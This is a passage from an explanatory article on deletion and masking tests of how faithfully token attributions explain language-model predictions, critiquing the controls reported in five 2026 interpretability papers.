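Suppose deleting the top three tokens flips the predicted label in 60 per cent of 500 reviews. It would be wrong to write that these tokens are "necessary for the model's predictions", because in the other 200 reviews the model gives the same label without them.

The claim also doesn't refer to a fixed set of tokens, since the explanation may pick "superb", "moving" and "cast" in one review and "dull", "plot" and "overlong" in the next. The 60 per cent measures how well an attribution method finds tokens that matter in this sample of reviews, not a property of any word. Some of the flips may also come from damage to the text.

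Even for a single word, "necessary in general" can mean either that deleting the word always removes the label or that no text gets the label without the word. For "superb", the longer toy sentence is a counterexample to the first claim, and "The acting is moving", which gets a probability of 0.881, is a counterexample to the second. Ordinary words will almost always fail both tests, because languages have many ways to praise a film. General necessity is more plausible for something like a secret phrase that a developer has trained a model to require before it gives a certain output.

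An accurate sentence for this result would be: "Deleting the top three tokens flipped the label in 60 per cent of 500 reviews (interval 56 to 64), against 15 per cent for random tokens." The 15 per cent is also invented, but the test can support everything the sentence claims.

A partial result like this is still worth having. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging an explanation method simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and a critic can always find an input where the two differ. They prefer to assess faithfulness by degree, either for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input. If the flip rate were 85 per cent on the shorter half of the reviews and 35 per cent on the longer half, a user would know when to trust the explanations, but could not tell this from the overall rate of 60 per cent. They leave open how to define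 these degrees and how faithful a method must be before it is good enough to use.

Claims about a method can sensibly be stated in degrees, but whether a particular word was necessary for a particular label is a yes-or-no question if the model always gives the same output for the same text.

### Claims that outrun their evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study the insides of language models often make stronger claims than their methods allow. They sort evidence using a ladder from Judea Pearl's work on causation, in which evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. The lowest rung holds associations, such as the fact that reviews with "superb" tend to be positive. The middle rung holds interventions, which show what happens on average when someone changes something. The top rung holds counterfactuals, which concern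 one particular case, such as what label this review would have received without "superb".

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how common the mismatch is. A language model, with some human checking, rated the rung of each method and the rung implied by the wording. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording implied a higher rung than the method. In one recurring pattern, a researcher disables a component, sees the behaviour change and calls the component "necessary".

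That percentage depends heavily on how one interprets verbs. When seven language models rated the same claims separately, the share they judged too strongly worded ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The rating guide classes "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, whereas Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as only an association. They caution that the figure measures how readers could interpret the wording and isn't evidence that the findings are wrong. Still, the mistakes they describe are easy to recognise in deletion tests.

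Joshi and colleagues' first case study is about confusing sufficient with necessary. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run, and the output changes. Researchers often then call that part "the mechanism" for the behaviour, but the experiment shows only that changing it is enough to shift the output, on average over the prompts tested. Changing other parts might have had the same effect, and the original behaviour might have survived without this one. They place necessity on the top rung because it is a claim about what would have happened to a specific input. To call a part the only mechanism, a researcher would also have to rule out the alternatives.

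### Rerunning the model on the same text

A tester can observe the effect of deleting an input token directly, by running the same model on the same text with and without it. A doctor always has to infer a drug's effect on a patient, because the doctor can't give the same patient the drug and withhold it at the same moment.

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual reasoning as working out the background conditions of the observed case, changing one thing, and computing the result under the same conditions. They object that activation patching makes the change without a proper model of those conditions. But if a language model has fixed weights and always picks the most probable token, the full text determines the output, apart from rounding noise. The tester has the full text, so there are no hidden conditions to work out, and deleting "superb" and rerunning the model computes the counterfactual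 directly.

Joshi and colleagues also class attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP as associational, because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data. They are right that nobody does, but a claim about why a model labelled a review concerns the model, not how people write reviews. A tester who deletes a word intervenes on the model's input.

So a single deletion can establish that a word was necessary for one output. Several conditions come attached.

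Whether a word is necessary depends on what takes its place. Deleting "superb" from the original toy sentence flips the label. But if "good" has a weight of +1.5, replacing "superb" with "good" gives a probability of 0.622, and the label stays positive. "Superb" is therefore necessary under deletion but not under this replacement. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) found such an effect for the features that models cite as reasons for their answers. Features that a model ranked higher had higher necessity scores under both replacement and removal, but the stronger change gave higher scores overall. A ranking of features may therefore stay the same under a different method even when the verdicts on individual features change.

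When a model samples its output, whether that output would have changed without a given token can depend on how the tester reruns the model. Suppose the toy model draws its label at random according to its probabilities and gets "positive". If the tester deletes "superb" and reruns the model with a new random number, it draws "negative" 73 per cent of the time. If the tester instead reuses the random number from the first run, and the model draws "positive" whenever that number is below the probability of positive, it draws "negative" 63 per cent of the time. Both procedures are reasonable. A tester who uses sampling should therefore report how often the output occurs with and without the token, rather than give a verdict from one rerun.

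For longer outputs, the tester also has to decide what counts as the same output. Nearly every token is necessary for the exact wording of a 300-word story, so it isn't useful to call a token necessary in that sense. Zhou and colleagues use a language model to judge whether two answers match. Javadov and colleagues first counted answers as the same only if they gave identical sets of genres. By that standard, adding the missing input changed the answer for 70 per cent of films in the median setting. When they also accepted sets that mostly overlapped, the figure fell to 63 per cent.

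Whether a word is necessary also depends on the rest of the text, since "superb" stops being necessary as soon as someone adds "and moving". The result applies only to the exact prompt tested, including its instructions, so another review needs a separate test.

A word can be necessary for an answer without being evidence for it. The question in a prompt is necessary for almost any answer, so deletion-based methods can give it most of the credit even when the information that determines the answer is in a retrieved passage, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found.

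A token can also be unnecessary even though the model used it, because the model may fall back on other evidence once the token is gone. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that the same happens inside models, where a second pathway can make a component dispensable even though the model uses it. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that their label "non-influential" means that they measured no change in the answer, and that the model may still have drawn on the information internally. If the predicted label stays the same after a deletion, it is accurate to say that the model "gave the same label without the word", but not that it "did not use the word".

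## Which controls recent studies report

Published removal tests include some of these controls and omit others. Five papers from 2026 illustrate how much the designs vary, but they are not a random sample, so they don't show how common each control is in the field.

Two of the papers propose new attribution methods. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, treat a model's internal state as moving with each token the model reads. They extract the main patterns in that movement and score a token highly if it moves the state far along them. (This is not the Joshi whose group examined causal claims.) *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares the probability of the model's response given the whole prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown.

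The other three papers use removal tests to answer questions about models. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from language models and checked whether explanations became less faithful. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, had models label non-English texts and explain the labels in either the language of the text or English.

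| | DMDIntel | Unknown-token score | Dementia detector | Smaller models | Explanation language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal method | whitespace | other tokens in their place | masking; a further test restores tokens | not reported in main text | a placeholder that keeps the length |
| Tokens removed | top k, value not reported | top k, value not reported in main text | top 5 to 50% | top 10 to 50% | the words the model cites |
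| Number followed | accuracy and confidence | score of the original response | probability of dementia | probability of the predicted label | flips of the predicted label |
| Compared with | two other methods | five other methods | two other models | the full-size model | explanations in the input language |
| Random tokens | not reported | not reported in main text | not reported | not reported in main text | not reported in main text |
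| Correct and wrong predictions | together | together | together | together | together |
| Texts | 1,000 per dataset | 7 prompts | 48 | 200 per dataset | not reported in main text |
| Repeats | not reported | not reported in main text | five training seeds | three seeds | five prompt wordings |
| Uncertainty | not reported | not reported in main text | standard deviations over seeds | Wilcoxon tests | permutation tests |
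| Wording | "most critical input features" | "truly necessary" | "weak or negative effects" | "less faithful" | "causally necessary" |

"Not reported" means only that the paper doesn't mention the control, which may still have been used. None of the five studies reports a random-token baseline, so there is no size-matching to assess. Other recent work does include such baselines, as in ICE and the π-Soft metrics.

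All five papers average scores over correct and wrong predictions. The dementia detector misclassified only about eight of the 48 transcripts in each training run, so reporting the two groups separately would have added little. Separate scores would have been more useful for the smaller models. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice questions, the five full-size models answered 29 to 33 per cent correctly, so their average scores mostly reflect explanations of wrong answers.

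### Better than other methods, or better than chance

Comparing attribution methods only with one another leaves open whether any of them beats a random choice of tokens.

Joshi and colleagues compared DMDIntel with integrated gradients and a simpler pattern-finding method, principal component analysis, using three fine-tuned models and three groups of texts (negative reviews, positive reviews and hateful posts). In their results, DMDIntel ranked last in four of the nine combinations on both accuracy and confidence, although they write that it consistently ranks first or second. Some gaps between methods are also tiny. On negative reviews with Llama, deleting the tokens chosen by DMDIntel lowered accuracy by 12.57 points, compared with 12.18 for integrated gradients, a difference of at most about four of the dataset's 1,000 sentences.

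Masking the chosen tokens lowered accuracy by 35 to 57 points on hateful posts and by 8 to 27 points on reviews. The loss may be larger on posts because the models answer "normal" when they have too little text, not because the methods found better tokens there. The models had to label each post hateful or normal, and this part of the test used only hateful posts, so a model with that default would lose accuracy whichever words were masked. Masking random tokens would show how much of the loss came from the default.

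The missing value of k matters for the same reason. Joshi and colleagues compare the top 20 tokens of each review with a list of important words from GPT-4.1. If the masking test also masked 20 tokens, it removed at least half of every review in the shortest group, which had 15 to 40 tokens. Two random sets of 20 tokens from a 40-token review share ten on average, so a random choice would often have included the important words.

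The paper's main evidence is the agreement with GPT-4.1's lists, and this agreement measures plausibility. Joshi and colleagues seem aware of this limitation, since they write in an appendix that finding these tokens does not imply that the model "relies solely on them". Their results section makes a less careful claim.

### Seven prompts

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* scores each prompt token by the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the response given the full prompt. The denominator is the average probability of the response over every token that could fill that position, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the prompt.

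Suppose only "superb" and "dull" could fill a gap, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, and the response has a probability of 0.8 after "superb" and 0.2 after "dull". The response's average probability is 0.35, and the score of "superb" is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the rest of the prompt makes "superb" 98 per cent likely, the average rises to 0.788 and the score falls to 0.015. The response depends on the word as much as before, but the model can now predict the word from the rest of the prompt. A token can therefore score low merely because it is redundant.

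The paper evaluates its score on six models and seven prompts, and reports that the score beats or comes close to five other methods in most cases. Seven prompts are very few to support this claim. On one model, a method would have to beat a rival on all seven prompts for a simple sign test to be significant (p = 0.016), since winning on six gives p = 0.125. Adding models doesn't help much, because every model gets the same seven prompts.

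The authors do take care over inference noise, which the other four papers don't discuss, and use deterministic settings to compute their score.

They also report an experiment on a single prompt, which began with "Passage" and asked a small Llama model when a space probe was launched. The model answered "1997?" and then drifted into remarks about grammar. When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model answered coherently that the answer was 1997. So "Passage" did contribute to the poor answer, compared with "Sentence". The researchers also infer that the passage-and-question format was unusual in the training data, but changing one word in one prompt can't establish that.

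### Comparing a model with a smaller version of itself

Tropeano and colleagues compare each model's comprehensiveness before and after removing some of its layers. They use LIME and SHAP and average over three seeds to cover variation in the explanations. However, comparing scores between two different models raises the problem that Edin and colleagues described, since the highest attainable score may differ between them.

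A likely reason for such a difference, according to Tropeano and colleagues, is that models tend to become less confident as they lose layers, which can lower the score. In an extreme case, removing 16 layers from Mistral reduced its accuracy on BoolQ from 83.6 to 50.1 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve on yes/no questions. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.344 to −0.003.

The more interesting claim is that faithfulness can change while accuracy stays the same. The clearest example is Llama 3 on BoolQ, explained here with LIME.

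| Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 82.3% | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 80.7% | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer made both scores much worse, but removing four, including that one, left them almost normal. Comprehensiveness also dipped at one layer on three other datasets, though by less.

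If the model had simply become less sensitive to missing words, both scores should have fallen, because keeping only a few tokens would also have changed its predictions less. The sufficiency score rose instead, so LIME probably ranked the tokens badly for this version of the model. It is less clear whether the missing layer caused the bad ranking, since it would be odd for removing three more layers to repair it. Rerunning that one setting would help more here than the significance tests, which can't detect a fault in a run.

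The paper also has 2,560 significance tests, across five models, 16 levels of removal, eight datasets, two attribution methods and two measures. If nothing had changed, about 128 of them would give p < 0.05 by chance. The main text mentions no correction for this. The broad pattern doesn't depend on one, but single asterisks in the tables might.

### The dementia detector

Of these studies, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's has the conclusion that best fits its controls. Their dementia detector is a BERT model that reads a transcript in a template ending with "Patient has diagnosis" and a blank, which it fills with a word such as "healthy" or "dementia". They trained it five times, with different seeds, on 213 transcripts and tested it on 48 others, half from people with dementia. Its accuracy was 83 per cent.

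They conclude that the model's internal representation of the blank contains information about the diagnosis, but that the highest-scoring words in the transcript don't faithfully explain the model's predictions.

To test the claim about the blank, they trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from that representation. Its macro-F1 was 0.799, and it fell to 0.470 after they shuffled the diagnoses, so the classifier wasn't just finding patterns in noise. The blank was also more informative than the model's summary of the whole text (p = 0.031). That p-value is 1/32, the smallest a one-sided test of this kind can give with five seeds.

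To test the claim about the words, they scored each word with integrated gradients, then masked or restored the words that most favoured dementia. They ran the same test on two ordinary classifiers with the same BERT base, training data and seeds. One received the plain transcript and the other the transcript inside the template. The table gives the results for the top 20 per cent of tokens, with standard deviations over the five seeds.

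| Model | Fall in probability of dementia after masking | Rise after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the blank | 0.006 ± 0.013 | −0.035 ± 0.040 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.014 ± 0.033 | 0.081 ± 0.039 |
| Ordinary classifier with template | 0.043 ± 0.041 | 0.079 ± 0.029 |

The two ordinary classifiers show that the restoring test can give a positive result. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether the explanations were bad or the test was too weak to detect good ones. The classifier with the template also rules out the template's wording as the whole cause. In the restoring test, the gap between the detector and either classifier is about five times its standard error over the seeds. The detector's result was also negative at 5 and 50 per cent.

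The masking test is much less clear. The gap between the detector and the plain classifier is about half a standard error, and all three falls are small. One reason may be that Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde track the probability of dementia on every transcript, including those of healthy people. If a model gives a healthy person's transcript a 0.10 probability of dementia, masking can't lower it by more than 0.10. The ranking matches the test, since the attribution scores are for the same class.

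The description of the restoring test is also unclear. Under the printed definition, the tester masks the selected tokens and then restores them, which gives back the original text, so the rise would equal the fall in the masking test. The reported numbers differ, so the test presumably started from a text with more tokens masked.

A random-token baseline would still have helped, because masking may raise the probability of dementia whichever words it removes. When the researchers ranked tokens by absolute score and masked half of them, that probability rose by 0.18 for the detector and by 0.33 and 0.39 for the classifiers. They suggest that many high-scoring tokens were evidence against dementia. Alternatively, the gaps left by masking may have resembled impaired speech. That possibility makes it harder to conclude that the detector's explanations are less faithful than the classifiers',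 since masking itself may affect the three models differently.

The more modest conclusion still holds, because the highlighted words did not behave like evidence for dementia in this test. A comparison with SHAP also supports caution about individual words. Of 20 words that integrated gradients ranked at the extremes, SHAP gave 11 the same direction, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde limit their claim to this pair of datasets and warn against treating the highlighted words as clinical reasons.

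### Explanations in English

Banerjee and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion but omit a control. They translated English texts into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and asked two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for a label, the input words that supported it, and a short explanation. Only the language of the explanation changed, while the cited words stayed in the input's language.

Banerjee and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the share of texts whose label flips when they mask the cited words. They define sufficiency as the share whose label stays the same when they keep only those words, so higher sufficiency is better, whereas in ERASER lower is better. When the models explained in English, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the words cited alongside English explanations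 are less "causally necessary" and read more like a summary written after the fact.

The table shows Qwen's results on Hindi e-SNLI, with sufficiency converted into the share of labels that flip.

| | Explained in Hindi | Explained in English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| Label flips after masking the cited words | 71.9% | 46.1% |
| Label flips after masking everything else | 74.7% | 61.3% |

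Several controls support the finding of a change. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the models didn't understand the texts any worse. Comprehensiveness varied by about 3 points across five prompt wordings, while the gap here is 26 points. The gap was significant in 19 of the 24 combinations under permutation tests, which check how often randomly relabelling the paired results would produce a gap as large. Most of the exceptions were in Bengali.

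But a lower flip rate in these checks could mean either that the cited words matter less or that the label has become harder to flip whatever the tester masks. The last row of the table makes the second explanation a serious possibility. In English, masking the cited words flipped fewer labels in all 24 combinations, and so did masking all the other words. The two flip rates are within 15 points of each other in 48 of the paper's 54 settings. They seem to rise and fall together, as they would if both mostly measured how easily masking disturbs the label.

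How plausible this is depends on whether the prompt for the masked text still included the instruction to explain in English, since that instruction could change how the model responds to gaps. The main text doesn't report whether the rerun kept it.

The number of cited words is another uncontrolled difference. In one of the paper's Hindi examples, the premise is that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella. With a Hindi explanation, the model cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them flipped the label. With an English explanation, it cited only the rain, and masking that changed nothing. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the umbrella drove the decision. But either word alone may be enough to support the label, as with "superb" and "moving" in the longer toy sentence. Masking the umbrella alone would have tested their suggestion.

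Length can't explain everything, however. If English explanations cited fewer words, keeping only those words should have given the model less information, and more labels should have flipped in the last row. In a Chinese example, the model cited a longer passage when it explained in English but left out a slur, and masking that passage didn't flip the label. This example fits Banerjee and colleagues' reading well.

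A size-matched random baseline for each language condition would help to choose between these readings. If random masking flipped 50 per cent of labels with Hindi explanations and 25 per cent with English ones, the cited words would beat random words by about 22 points in Hindi and 21 in English, and the apparent loss of faithfulness would almost disappear. If random masking flipped 30 per cent in both, the advantage would be 42 points in Hindi and 16 in English, and the paper's conclusion would be much better supported.
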